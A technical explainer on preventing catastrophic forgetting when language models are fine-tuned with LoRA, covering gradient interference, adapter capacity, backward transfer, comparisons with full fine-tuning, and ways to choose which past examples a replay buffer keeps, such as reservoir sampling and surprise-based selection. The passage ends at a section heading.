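# Replaying past-task data to prevent forgetting when language models are fine-tuned with LoRA

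## Forgetting, low-rank adapters and replay: the basics

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The fine-tuning data is much smaller and narrower, such as a few thousand support tickets or a set of meeting transcripts with their summaries. In continual fine-tuning, developers train one model on a sequence of tasks. The model's performance on earlier tasks then tends to drop, and sometimes the general abilities it had before any fine-tuning also decline. Researchers call this drop forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is steep.

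Replay is an old and simple remedy for forgetting that mixes some of the earlier data, or a substitute for it, into the training for each later task. It is usually compared with joint training, where the model trains on all the tasks at once. Most people treat the result of joint training as the best that replay could reach, but joint training requires keeping all the data and retraining from scratch whenever a new task arrives.

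### Why training on new data damages old abilities

Training proceeds in small steps. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers, and the gradient is the direction in the space of weights along which that loss rises fastest. At each step the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, moves them a little way against the gradient. Write g_new for the gradient of the loss on the new task, g_old for the gradient of the loss on an old task, and η for the step size. After one plain step on new data, the old loss changes by approximately

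change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so the new training also helps the old task, but when it is negative, the old loss rises. Training on new data alone never computes g_old, so nothing keeps the product positive. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, enforced this condition by storing a few old examples, computing the gradients on them, and altering any step whose dot product with an old gradient was negative.

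The gradients can conflict because tasks share weights. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) tested this explanation by identifying the model components that mattered for both of two tasks, freezing them, and fine-tuning only the rest on one task. Performance on the other task improved in every combination of model and task pair, by between 2% and 84% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. This wide range suggests that overlap does far more damage for some pairs than for others.

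Practical optimizers do not follow the current gradient alone. Adam, the most common one, steps along a running average of recent gradients. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) trained three small language models on sentiment classification and then on news topics, in 18 runs. In all 18, the models ended up giving less probability to the old set of answers (in effect, "positive" or "negative"), but in 16 they got better at choosing between those answers. Three runs ended with zero accuracy on the old task when any word counted as a possible answer, but with 63% to 81% when only the old answers were compared. In all 13 runs whose updates they retraced, the stored gradients pushed the probability of the old answers down while the current gradient pushed it up. These are tiny models giving one-word answers, but the result suggests that a score of zero may mean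 the model now answers in the wrong vocabulary.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, similarly found that models stopped showing a behaviour long before they lost the internal representations behind it. They pretrained models on an artificial grammar, then continued training on text that used only some of its rules. When half the rules were missing, the share of those rules in the models' output quickly fell from about one half to almost nothing, but the representations of the rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more steps. Halving the learning rate roughly doubled how long the behaviour lasted and quadrupled how long the representations lasted. The researchers saw the same separation in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one. If much early forgetting suppresses behaviour but leaves the representations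 intact, a modest number of past examples might be enough to undo it.

### What a LoRA adapter changes

A language model consists mostly of large matrices of weights. Full fine-tuning trains all of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each original matrix W and training two thin matrices, B and A, whose product adds to it:

W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable weights, about 0.4% of the original matrix. The rank is the inner dimension that B and A share, and the trained pairs of matrices make up the adapter. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so that BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as before. (In practice a constant also scales the product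 BA.)

Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Schulman (2025) reported in *LoRA Without Regret* that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could hold.

A model fine-tuned with LoRA can still forget, even though W is frozen. Removing the adapter restores the original model but also discards everything learned through the adapter. While the adapter is in place, A reduces each layer input to 8 numbers and B turns them into a correction to the layer's output. The layer makes such a correction for every input, whether it comes from the newest task, an old one or an ordinary conversation. When the same adapter is then trained on another task, the new gradients change the weights that encode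 the previous tasks. A developer could instead train a separate adapter for each task, but would then need to know which task each incoming request belongs to.

### The replay objective

Replay changes the loss that the optimizer minimizes. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, a method for scheduling replay during LoRA fine-tuning, give the standard form:

total loss = (average loss on new data) + λ × (average loss on past data)

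The past data comes from a buffer, the stored set of earlier examples, and the weight λ sets how much it counts. The step now follows g_new + λ g_old, so the estimate from above becomes

change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new + λ |g_old|²)

The added term can only lower the old loss. It is small while the model still does well on the old task, because g_old is then small, and it usually grows as the old loss rises. The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the buffer resembles the old data it was drawn from.

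Many training scripts contain no explicit λ. They put past and new examples into the same batches and average the loss over all of them. With one past example for every four new ones, that average is 0.8 times the new loss plus 0.2 times the past loss, which amounts to λ = 0.25. (Scripts that average over tokens, the word pieces that a model reads, give long examples more weight than this.)

### A running example, and three meanings of "1% replay"

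Suppose a single adapter is trained on five tasks in sequence, each with 5,000 training examples, and is now on the fifth. This task size is realistic. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 examples for each of the eight tasks in TRACE, a common benchmark for continual fine-tuning.

The four old tasks supply 20,000 examples. A buffer of 2% of them holds 400, or 100 per old task if divided evenly. Buffer size is the number of past examples stored, while the replay ratio is the number of past examples used in training per new example. At a ratio of 1:4, one epoch (a full pass through the 5,000 new examples) also includes 1,250 past examples. Since the buffer holds only 400, each stored example appears about three times per epoch, while each new example appears once. The mixture fraction is the share of past examples among all training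 examples, here 1,250 out of 6,250, or 20%.

A paper that reports "1% replay" could mean any of these quantities. In the running example they come out as follows.

| What the 1% refers to | Past examples in storage | Past examples shown per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer size: 1% of the old data | 200 | Not specified |
| Replay ratio: 1 past example per 100 new | Not specified | 50 |
| Mixture fraction: 1% of all training examples | Not specified | About 51 |

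The replay ratio (past examples per new example) and the mixture fraction (past examples as a share of all examples) are nearly equal at 1% but differ more at higher values. With one past example for every two new ones, the ratio is 50% and the mixture fraction is 33%.

The confusion occurs within single papers. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) includes two replay baselines. One stores 1% of each previous task's examples and rehearses them after training on the current task. The other draws about 1% of the stored data at each stage and mixes it into the current batches. Taken literally, the first replays 200 past examples in the running example and the second replays 2. Chen and colleagues define the buffer's cap as a percentage of the *new* task's data, but describe their replay baseline as using that percentage of *each prior*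 task's data. At 1%, those descriptions give 50 and 350 examples by the eighth task.

Even the number of examples can be misleading, because examples vary in length. The average in TRACE ranges from 39 tokens for one set of arithmetic questions to 3,550 for meeting transcripts, so 50 transcripts contain about 90 times as much text as 50 of those questions. It also matters whether past examples are added to the new ones or replace some of them. The replay baseline in *UniMem* (2026) replaces 10% of the current examples with past ones. In the running example, that would leave 500 past examples and 4,500 new ones, a ratio of 1:9.

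### Measuring forgetting: backward transfer

The standard measure comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato. Test the model on every task after each stage of training, and write R(i, j) for its accuracy on task j after it has finished training on task i. With T tasks in total, backward transfer is

BWT = [sum over i = 1 to T − 1 of (R(T, i) − R(i, i))] / (T − 1)

That is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the moment the model learned each one and the end of the sequence. Negative values mean forgetting. Here is an invented sequence of three tasks, with accuracies in percent:

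| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 80 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 84 | 85 | |
| After training on task 3 | 66 | 81 | 90 |

Task 1 fell from 80 to 66, a change of −14, and task 2 fell from 85 to 81, a change of −4. Backward transfer is therefore (−14 − 4) / 2 = −9 points. The sum excludes task 3 because no other task came after it.

The accuracy of 84 that the model reached on task 1 after the second stage, and later lost, does not count either. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, instead measured forgetting from the best earlier score. On the same numbers, that gives losses of 18 and 4, an average of 11. Comparing figures across papers therefore requires checking which measure each paper uses.

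Chen and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, on the eight TRACE tasks in order and measured a backward transfer of −13.9 points. One method they tested adds a KL penalty, an extra loss that grows as the model's predicted word probabilities move away from those of an earlier model. Its backward transfer was −1.0, much better than plain replay's −4.3, but its average final accuracy was lower, 61.2% against 62.6%, mostly because it had barely learned to summarize meetings. Backward transfer should therefore be reported with final accuracy, since a model can score well on it by learning little from the new tasks.

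### Before language models

Catastrophic forgetting was known long before LoRA. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work, traces its discovery to a 1989 paper by McCloskey and Cohen. They trained a small neural network on the 17 sums that involve adding one, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the sums that involve adding two. Accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one, by contrast, forget the first only gradually. Ratcliff found the same abrupt loss in other networks in 1990, and researchers already suspected that it happened because old and new knowledge shared the same weights.

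One early remedy for forgetting was rehearsal, which mixes old items in with the new. Researchers tried many ways of choosing the old items, and all of them reduced forgetting. In 1995 Robins showed that rehearsal can help even when the old items are unavailable. He fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these made-up pairs into later training. The pairs worked less well than real examples, but the method was a precursor of self-generated replay, in which a language model writes its own past data. McRae and Hetherington reported in 1993 that pretraining on random samples from a highly regular domain eliminated forgetting, a result that now looks optimistic.

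Deep learning researchers adopted the idea as experience replay, a technique already used in reinforcement learning (training by reward) to get more out of each trial. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) trained a single network on three tasks in a simulated 3D world. When the network learned the tasks simultaneously, it did about as well as three separate networks, so it had enough capacity for all three. When it learned them in turn, its score on one task dropped from 32 to 18. Training on an even mixture of new and past experience, with a KL penalty on the past part, brought the score back to 31.

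Chaudhry and colleagues then tried replay with a very small buffer on sequences of image-classification tasks. Each batch combined 10 new images with 10 from the buffer. Storing one image per class raised average accuracy by 7 to 17 percentage points across four benchmarks. The network did better on old-task images outside the buffer, although the researchers had expected it to simply memorize the stored ones. They concluded that the new task's data limited the memorization.

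## What LoRA prevents on its own, and what replay adds

Experiments disagree on whether LoRA prevents enough forgetting to make replay unnecessary. Some find that it almost eliminates forgetting, while others find that it forgets as much as full fine-tuning, or more, even though an adapter can have only 0.4% as many weights as the matrix it modifies. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much the adapters learned.

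### Why a low-rank update can still do damage

A low rank limits the variety of the change that an adapter can make, but not its size or its effect on old tasks. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, gives the exact relation for a single layer. Split the update BA into r independent parts, where part j has strength σ_j and responds to inputs along a direction v_j. Collect the inputs that the layer receives on old-task examples as the rows of a matrix K. Adding BA then changes the layer's outputs on those examples by

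total squared change = σ_1² |K v_1|² + … + σ_r² |K v_r|²

The term |K v_j|² measures how far the old inputs extend along v_j. If a rank-1 update has strength 2 and an old input has length 3 along its direction, the squared change is 2² × 3² = 36. If a rank-8 update has eight parts of strength 2, but the input has length only 0.1 along each of their directions, the squared change is 8 × 2² × 0.1² = 0.32, even though the rank is eight times higher. Methods that train orthogonal adapters try to keep these terms near zero, but ordinary LoRA training does not. The formula also assumes that the old inputs stay fixed, but with adapters at every layer, changes in early layers alter the inputs to later layers.

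Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, tested how much rank matters. They trained GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million weights, on eight text domains in turn, using 200,000 tokens from each. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. With adapters on the output matrix of each attention layer, final perplexity on the seven earlier domains was 12.2% higher than the pretrained model's at rank 1, 11.7% higher at rank 8 and 13.3% higher at rank 16. With adapters on all four attention matrices, the increase was 21.6% at rank 8 and 27.4% at rank 16.

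Yao and colleagues blame the new output directions that BA introduces, which the 2024 paper *LoRA vs Full Fine-Tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence* called intruder dimensions. They argue formally that adding BA can take a layer's outputs outside the space that the original matrix spans. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a square weight matrix normally spans the whole output space already. Their measurements are more persuasive. After training on the eight domains, the overlap between the ten strongest directions of the adapted and original matrices was 0.53 under LoRA, where 1 would mean no change. Under their own method, which only rescales features the model already has, it was 0.91.

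### Three ways to use adapters over a sequence

A developer training a model on several tasks in sequence can keep training one adapter, merge a new adapter into the model after each task, or store a separate adapter for each task. The table assumes t tasks and adapters of rank r.

| Arrangement | What happens at a new task | Rank of the total change | What the system needs at use |
|---|---|---|---|
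| Shared adapter | Training continues on the same A and B | At most r | One model |
| Merged adapters | The trainer adds BA to W and starts a fresh adapter | At most t × r | One model |
| Separate adapters | The trainer stores the old adapter and starts another on the original model | At most r for each task | The right adapter for each request |

Merging each task's adapter into W before training the next one keeps the earlier updates intact and lets the total weight change use more directions as tasks accumulate, unlike continued training of a shared adapter. But the new adapter still affects the model's outputs on old inputs, so merging reduces interference without removing it.

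Wu compared these two arrangements, without replay, on a Qwen model with 125 billion weights. The model was trained on seven languages one after another, including Navajo, Armenian and Amharic, to produce the correct inflected form of a word. Each language had 5,000 training examples. By the end, accuracy on the six earlier languages had dropped by an average of 11.7 points with the shared adapter and 7.0 points with merged ones. In Navajo, both models got 23 of 64 test words right just after learning the language, but the shared adapter finished with 8 and the merged ones with 11.

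The effect on general ability was larger. The original model solved 71 of 128 mathematics problems, the model with the shared adapter solved 32, and the model with merged adapters solved 94. Most of this difference probably came from answer format. The grader could not extract a final answer from 56 of the original model's outputs, compared with 96 for the shared adapter and 33 for the merged ones. All these figures come from one training run and one task order. Wu found the same ranking on Llama-3-8B, but there the merged adapters had trained on more data.

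Yao and colleagues tried something close to merging. They trained a fresh rank-1 adapter for each domain, froze it, and stacked the next one on top. The stack had as many weights as their shared rank-8 adapter, and it cut forgetting on earlier domains from 11.7% to 4.1%. Because every adapter stays active, the later ones still alter the model's output on earlier domains.

Separate adapters avoid the interference as long as the system picks the right one. The choice is trivial when users select a task from a menu, but an open-ended chat system has to classify each request, and a wrong choice gives the user a model that never trained on the task. *COLA* (2025), a system for dialogue tasks, keeps the base model frozen and retrieves the adapter using an autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct its input. It needs no large buffer of past dialogues, but its store of adapters grows with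 the number of tasks. In *When One Adapter Speaks for Many*, Dieudonné, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026) found that adapters trained on different tasks overlap heavily. Their method limits the growth by deciding during training whether to add an adapter or reuse existing ones. It cut the number of active adapters by 20% to 70% without losing accuracy on standard benchmarks.

Replay therefore matters most for shared and merged adapters, where a single set of weights has to serve every task.

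### Whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues adapted language models to code and mathematics. With LoRA, the models learned less of the new material than with full fine-tuning, but they also kept more of what they already knew.

The recent result that most strongly favours LoRA comes from Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*. Pandey trained BERT-base, a small model often used to classify text, on four tasks in sequence, with five runs per method. Average forgetting was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with rank-8 LoRA. However, the fully fine-tuned models finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%.

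Average accuracy just after learning each task was about 79% for full fine-tuning and about 60% for LoRA. These figures add back the accuracy lost on the three of four tasks that had time to be forgotten (for full fine-tuning, 64.5 + 3/4 × 19.9). Always giving the most common answer would also score about 60% on average across these four validation sets, so the adapters had probably learned little that could be forgotten.

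Pandey also tested why LoRA reduces forgetting. Training only the final classification layer, with no adapter, caused 3.1 points of forgetting, close to LoRA's 2.6 in the same experiment. Fully training the last two of the twelve layers caused 14.8. Pandey concludes that LoRA helps mainly because it freezes nearly all of the model's weights, and that low rank itself matters less. LoRA's protection also varied by task. In a sequence of six tasks, its average forgetting was 5.6 points, but accuracy at recognizing paraphrases fell by about 36 points.

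*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) injected new knowledge into Qwen2.5-1.5B and counted the items that each model learned and forgot. When LoRA and full fine-tuning learned about the same amount, LoRA had at most a small advantage in forgetting. On a set of medical questions, full fine-tuning learned 191 items and forgot 264, while LoRA learned 193 and forgot 286. On three other sets, both methods learned the same number of items, and LoRA forgot between 12 fewer and 1 more than full fine-tuning.

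*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) similarly found that LoRA and full fine-tuning caused comparable forgetting in translation when the adapters covered all the attention matrices and linear projections. The paper suggests that the 2024 result differed because the base models could already translate well, whereas code and mathematics required a bigger change.

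LoRA can forget more than full fine-tuning while also learning less. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on material from Brazil's official clinical guidelines. On unrelated benchmarks, full fine-tuning lost an average of 1.9 points with the smaller training set and 4.7 with the larger. LoRA lost more in both cases and learned less of the medicine. The gap was widest on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, where LoRA lost 11.1 and 14.1 points. The proposed cause is again intruder dimensions. Riemer and colleagues also measured a 15.4-point loss under plain LoRA, and Marek and colleagues found that LoRA did not forget less. A later section discusses both studies.

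LoRA tends to cause less forgetting than other adapter methods. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six adapter methods on language and image models, and LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the exceptions, which used a small adapter on a Qwen model, an unusually high learning rate made LoRA the worst of the six.

Differences in learning rate and in which layers get adapters may explain part of the dispute, because both affect how much an adapter learns. Pandey put adapters on only two of the attention matrices in each layer. Schulman found that adapters restricted to attention do worse than adapters on every matrix, even when a higher rank gives them the same number of weights. A developer who improves an adapter until it matches full fine-tuning on the new task may lose the low forgetting of a weaker adapter.

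### How much an adapter can hold

An adapter that must serve several tasks also needs enough capacity for all of them. *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (2026), a post from Engram, a company that trains customized models, measures this capacity in bits. A token to which the model gives probability 1/8 takes 3 bits to encode, and a text takes the sum of −log₂(probability) over its tokens. The amount by which training reduces this total for a dataset is the information that the adapter has stored about it. In one of Engram's examples, a rank-6 adapter on a single layer stored 6.67 of a dataset's 6.75 kilobytes. Higher-rank adapters store more in total, but less for each weight added.

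In the running example, suppose that each answer takes 20 bits to encode under the original model. A task with 5,000 examples then contains 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, and the five tasks together contain up to 62.5 kilobytes, or less if they share information. A rank that is high enough for one task may therefore be too low for a shared adapter that also replays the other four. Merging the adapter after each task and starting a new one provides fresh capacity every time, but each new adapter must also fit the replayed examples on which the model has gotten worse.

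Schulman found that when a dataset is too large for its adapter, training becomes less efficient, but the loss does not hit a hard floor. A developer may therefore see slow progress on the new task and blame the replay. In reinforcement learning, which needed very little capacity, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at low ranks.

Yao and colleagues' rank results showed that more capacity does not prevent forgetting by itself, and Wu makes the same point mathematically. If a shared adapter's rank is too low to fit two tasks at once, some loss on the old task is unavoidable. Raising the rank removes that obstacle, but training on new data alone does not push the optimizer towards a solution that works for both tasks.

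### LoRA against full fine-tuning as replay shrinks

If LoRA limits changes to the model and replay corrects them, each should matter most when the other is weak. Hickok (2025), in *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay*, tested this by varying the replay ratio with and without LoRA. Hickok pretrained a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, on 600 classes of photographs, then trained it on 20 tasks of 6 new classes each. In the LoRA runs, Hickok trained a new adapter for each task and then merged it into the model.

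Hickok scored the models in two settings. The first covered only the 120 new classes. The second also covered the 600 pretraining classes, and the replayed images included pretraining data.

| Replay ratio | Full fine-tuning: accuracy when only new classes count | Better method when only new classes count | Better method when pretraining classes count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 73.8% | Full fine-tuning | No clear lead for LoRA |
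| 1:2 | 72.8% | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
| 1:4 | 71.1% | About where the lead ends | LoRA |
| 1:10 | 63.8% | LoRA | LoRA |

When only the new classes counted, full fine-tuning lost less than 3 points as the replay ratio fell from 1:1 to 1:4, then more than 7 points between 1:4 and 1:10. LoRA declined much more slowly. With plenty of replay, the old examples already limited forgetting under full fine-tuning, and LoRA's constraints only made the model worse at learning new classes. Hickok tried ranks from 4 to 128, so a badly chosen rank does not explain the result.

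When the model had to retain the pretraining classes, LoRA led at every ratio below 1:1. But full fine-tuning got only slightly worse as the ratio fell. From 1:1 to 1:10, its accuracy dropped from 59.7% to 58.7% on the pretraining classes and from 58.5% to 56.6% on the new tasks.

Task size also mattered. Hickok split 120 new classes into between 4 and 60 tasks, with 1:1 replay. LoRA beat full fine-tuning only when tasks had about 3 classes or fewer and pretraining knowledge counted toward the score. Large tasks need more learning, which favours full fine-tuning.

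There are several reasons not to carry these thresholds straight over to language models. Every new class adds an output to an image classifier, whereas a language model answers every task in the same vocabulary. Hickok had the original pretraining images to replay, and developers who fine-tune someone else's language model rarely have its pretraining text. The replay loss also rewarded the model for matching the predictions of earlier versions of itself, which plain replay does not do. Hickok acknowledges that the tests covered only image classification and only tens of tasks, and expects LoRA to become more competitive as models grow, because a larger model already has more of the skills that a new task needs. (The same paper proposes a separate consolidation phase after each task, which belongs with the costs of replay.)

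The pattern probably does carry over. A developer who can replay only a little past-task data should lean towards LoRA, while one who can replay plenty and has large new tasks should at least try full fine-tuning.

### What replay adds in language and speech

Yao and colleagues added replay to their rank-8 adapter on GPT-2 Large. After training on each domain, they stored 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and every fourth step of later training drew on this buffer. Perplexity on the earlier domains ended 13.7% below the original model's with replay and 11.7% above it without. Replay slightly weakened learning of new domains. Just after training on each domain, perplexity on it had fallen by an average of 22.4% with replay, compared with 24.3% without.

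The change of sign is impressive, but some forgetting remained. The figures compare the final model with the pretrained one, so a domain that improved by about 22% when the model learned it and ended about 14% better had lost part of its gain. The buffer was also larger than "128 stored sequences" suggests. Sixteen sequences hold 16,384 tokens, about 8% of the 200,000 that each domain supplied, and a quarter of the training steps used stored sequences.

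Their own rescaling method reached nearly the same result with no stored data. Perplexity ended 13.4% below its original level, and adding replay improved that only to 15.1%. However, the model learned less about each new domain with this method, improving by 17.3% on average. Here again, restraining the weights more tightly prevented some of the forgetting that replay would prevent, but it also reduced learning.

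*Combining Replay and LoRA for Continual Learning in Natural Language Understanding* (Borhanifard, Faili and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) also pairs the two techniques. Pandey groups it with work showing that replay, separate parameters or stronger freezing can each reduce interference between tasks.

Forgetting was much more severe when the new tasks were in a different medium. In *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training*, Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2025) taught an 11-billion-parameter Llama model first to transcribe speech, then to produce it, then to answer spoken questions. At each stage they mixed in a random sample from every earlier dataset, each 0.5% the size of the current dataset. To protect the model's original text abilities, they also replayed instructions and answers that a related Llama model had written. In the third stage, with three earlier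 datasets, the model saw about 3 past examples for every 200 new ones.

| Test, with accuracy in percent | Original model | After three stages, no replay | After three stages, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions (LLaMA-Questions) | 70.0 | 14.3 | 66.3 |
| Written trivia questions | 78.9 | 6.0 | 66.4 |
| Following written instructions (IFEval) | 77.1 | 20.1 | 57.9 |
| Spoken questions, written answers (LLaMA-Questions) | Not applicable | 7.3 | 50.3 |

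This small share of past data recovered most of the lost accuracy on written questions, though instruction following stayed 19 points below its starting level. Replay also helped the new skill, because the model needs its old knowledge to answer a spoken question. A model that had lost that knowledge could transcribe the question without knowing the answer.

Two simpler repairs, applied after training, helped little. Lowering the adapter's scaling constant from 16 to 14 raised accuracy on the first test from 14.3% to 16.0%, and averaging the weights from different stages raised it to at most 19.3%.

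Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for plain LoRA. Hsiao and colleagues used rank-64 adapters on the attention matrices, but they also fully trained the embedding layer, the output layer and the last five attention layers. Training those layers in full may have caused much of the collapse. The replayed text also came from the same collection that they converted into speech for the third stage, so some of the replay served as practice for the new task.

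Replay helps less when the model has forgotten little. In the Brazilian healthcare experiments, full fine-tuning on the smaller training set lowered the model's score on unrelated benchmarks by only 1.9 points. Adding general web text equal to 50% replay recovered about half a point but lowered the score on one of the two tests of the new medical material by about 6 points.

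## Choosing which past examples to keep and when to show them

In the running example, the developer has to choose which 400 of the 20,000 past examples to keep in the buffer and when to show them in later training. Random choice is the usual default. Of the more complex rules, most have beaten it by a few points at best, and several have done worse.

### Random choice

The simplest method is to store a random sample of each task's examples when the task ends. Reservoir sampling, which Vitter published in 1985, processes examples one at a time and keeps the buffer a uniform random sample of everything seen so far, so it works even when the boundaries between tasks are unknown. *Beyond Class Marginals* (2026) describes it as standard when data arrives in a continuous stream.

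*Keep Rehearsing and Refining* (2026), which applies replay to vehicle routing, gives a rule for choosing which examples to keep. While the buffer has free slots, every new example goes in. Once the buffer is full, the Nth example enters with probability M/N, where M is the number of slots, and overwrites a slot picked at random.

| Arrival | Chance of entering | What happens | Buffer afterwards |
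|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Certain | They fill the free slots | A, B, C |
| D | 3/4 | D overwrites B | A, D, C |
| E | 3/5 | E does not enter | A, D, C |
| F | 3/6 | F overwrites A | F, D, C |

Before the run began, all six examples had the same chance, 1/2, of being in the final buffer. A, for instance, has a 3/4 chance of staying in the buffer when D arrives, 4/5 when E arrives and 5/6 when F arrives, and these multiply to 1/2.

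Reservoir sampling gives each task slots in proportion to its size. In the running example, the four old tasks would get 100 slots each, give or take 9. If one of them had only 500 examples, it would get about 13. *Beyond Class Marginals* lists variants that even out the shares, but a developer who knows the task boundaries can use an equal random quota. This divides the 400 slots among the tasks so far, so each task's share falls from 400 to 200, 133 and then 100. Whenever a new task joins the buffer, the developer deletes a random part of each older task's share.

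### Keeping the least likely sequences

A random sample consists mostly of typical examples, which the model may remember anyway. Surprise selection instead keeps the sequences that the model finds least likely. The score is the average, over the T tokens in a sequence, of how improbable the model found each one:

surprise = −(1/T) × [sum over tokens of log p(token, given the tokens before it)]

With base-2 logarithms, a sequence of four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16 has a total surprise of 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 8 bits, or 2 bits per token. A sequence of four tokens that each have probability 1/2 averages 1 bit per token, so the buffer would keep the first sequence and drop the second.

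One way to fill the replay buffer is to keep the old examples that the model predicts worst. These examples usually have large gradients, so replaying them should lower the loss on old tasks more than replaying well-predicted ones. However, the buffer then no longer resembles the old data, and the rule also favours mislabelled or garbled examples, which teach the model nothing useful.

Early attempts to select examples by surprise or loss did worse than random sampling. In *How Relevant is Selective Memory Population in Lifelong Language Learning?*, Araujo, Balabin and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on five text-classification datasets in turn and compared seven selection rules, with a buffer of 10% of the data. Reservoir sampling averaged 71.0% accuracy, and keeping a random percentage of each task averaged 70.3%. Surprise selection, which measured how much the model's uncertainty changed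 from one batch to the next, averaged 60.9%. New tasks tend to score high on this measure, so the buffer filled up with recent examples and lost the early ones. Keeping the batches with the highest loss had the same problem and averaged 63.7%. Once the buffer could hold half of all the data, the rules performed about equally well. On question answering, where the tasks resembled one another, all seven rules scored between 56.0 and 58.4.

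### SuRe: surprise within equal quotas

*SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) fixed the crowding problem by ranking examples only within their own task. It gives every task an equal quota and fills it with that task's most surprising sequences.

Hazard and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large, an older model with about 770 million weights, using rank-8 adapters on two of the attention matrices in each layer. They trained on one sequence of four classification tasks with 5,000 training examples each, and another of fifteen tasks with 1,000 each. The buffer held 2% of the data, which is about 300 examples in the longer sequence, or 20 per task by the end. They give the replay ratio as 1:2, but their algorithm, read literally, adds 32 past examples to every second batch of 64 new ones, which is 1:4. The table shows average accuracy on all tasks at the end of training, in percent, over three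 task orders.

| Method | Four tasks | Fifteen tasks | Origin of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on each task in turn, no replay | 39.3 | 4.2 | Copied |
| Replay from a reservoir | 76.9 | 69.1 | New run |
| Replay with surprise selection | 77.2 | 72.1 | New run |
| Reservoir, plus a slowly averaged second adapter | 77.8 | 72.5 | New run |
| Surprise selection, plus the second adapter | 78.1 | 75.1 | New run |
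| A separate model for each task | 70.0 | 78.1 | Copied |
| Joint training | 80.0 | 76.3 | Copied |

The copied scores, like those of most of the competing methods, come from a 2024 paper by Qiao and Mahdavi. The 4.2% and 69.1% scores therefore come from different research groups' code, though a difference in code is unlikely to explain a gap of 65 points. The joint-training score is a less reliable reference. When Hazard and colleagues reran surprise selection with training settings from another paper, it scored 77.3% on the fifteen tasks, above the copied score for joint training. Changing the settings raised the score by 5 points, compared with 3 points from replacing the reservoir with surprise selection.

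A smaller check on Llama 3.1 8B used one task order per sequence and included its own runs without replay and with joint training. On the fifteen tasks, the model scored 22.9% without replay, 50.5% with ordinary replay, 68.5% with surprise selection and 69.1% with joint training. This is by far the best result for surprise selection, but it may be largely due to the equal quotas.

On T5, Hazard and colleagues measured the effect of the quota separately from that of surprise selection. With a 300-slot buffer and a 1:2 replay ratio, reservoir replay scored 71.0%, random selection within an equal quota 73.4%, and surprise selection within the same quota 74.2%. The quota therefore added 2.4 points and surprise selection 0.9. At other buffer sizes and replay ratios, surprise selection ranged from 0.2 points worse than random selection within the quota to 1.7 points better. These differences are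 close to the noise, since what appears to be the same configuration, surprise selection scored before each task, reached 72.1% in the paper's main comparison and 73.6% in a later one.

How Hazard and colleagues scored surprise mattered more. When they scored only the label, such as the topic of a news story, accuracy dropped to 64.9% on four tasks and 61.2% on fifteen, well below plain reservoir replay. A label is only a word or two long, so all examples with the same label get similar scores. If the model assigns "science" a lower probability than "sports", almost all the top-ranked examples are science stories. Hazard and colleagues suggest that some classes therefore never entered the buffer. Scoring the whole sequence spreads the choice across classes, because examples with the same label still have different text. Averaging the scores over tokens also worked better than summing them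 (74.2% against 72.8%), since a sum favours long sequences.

They also varied when a task's examples enter the buffer. Storing them before training on the task makes them compete with older examples for replay, which favours new learning. Storing them afterwards instead raised scores by about 1 point on fifteen tasks but lowered them by up to 1.7 points on four. Rescoring each example whenever the model replayed it did not help.

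### Fast and slow adapters

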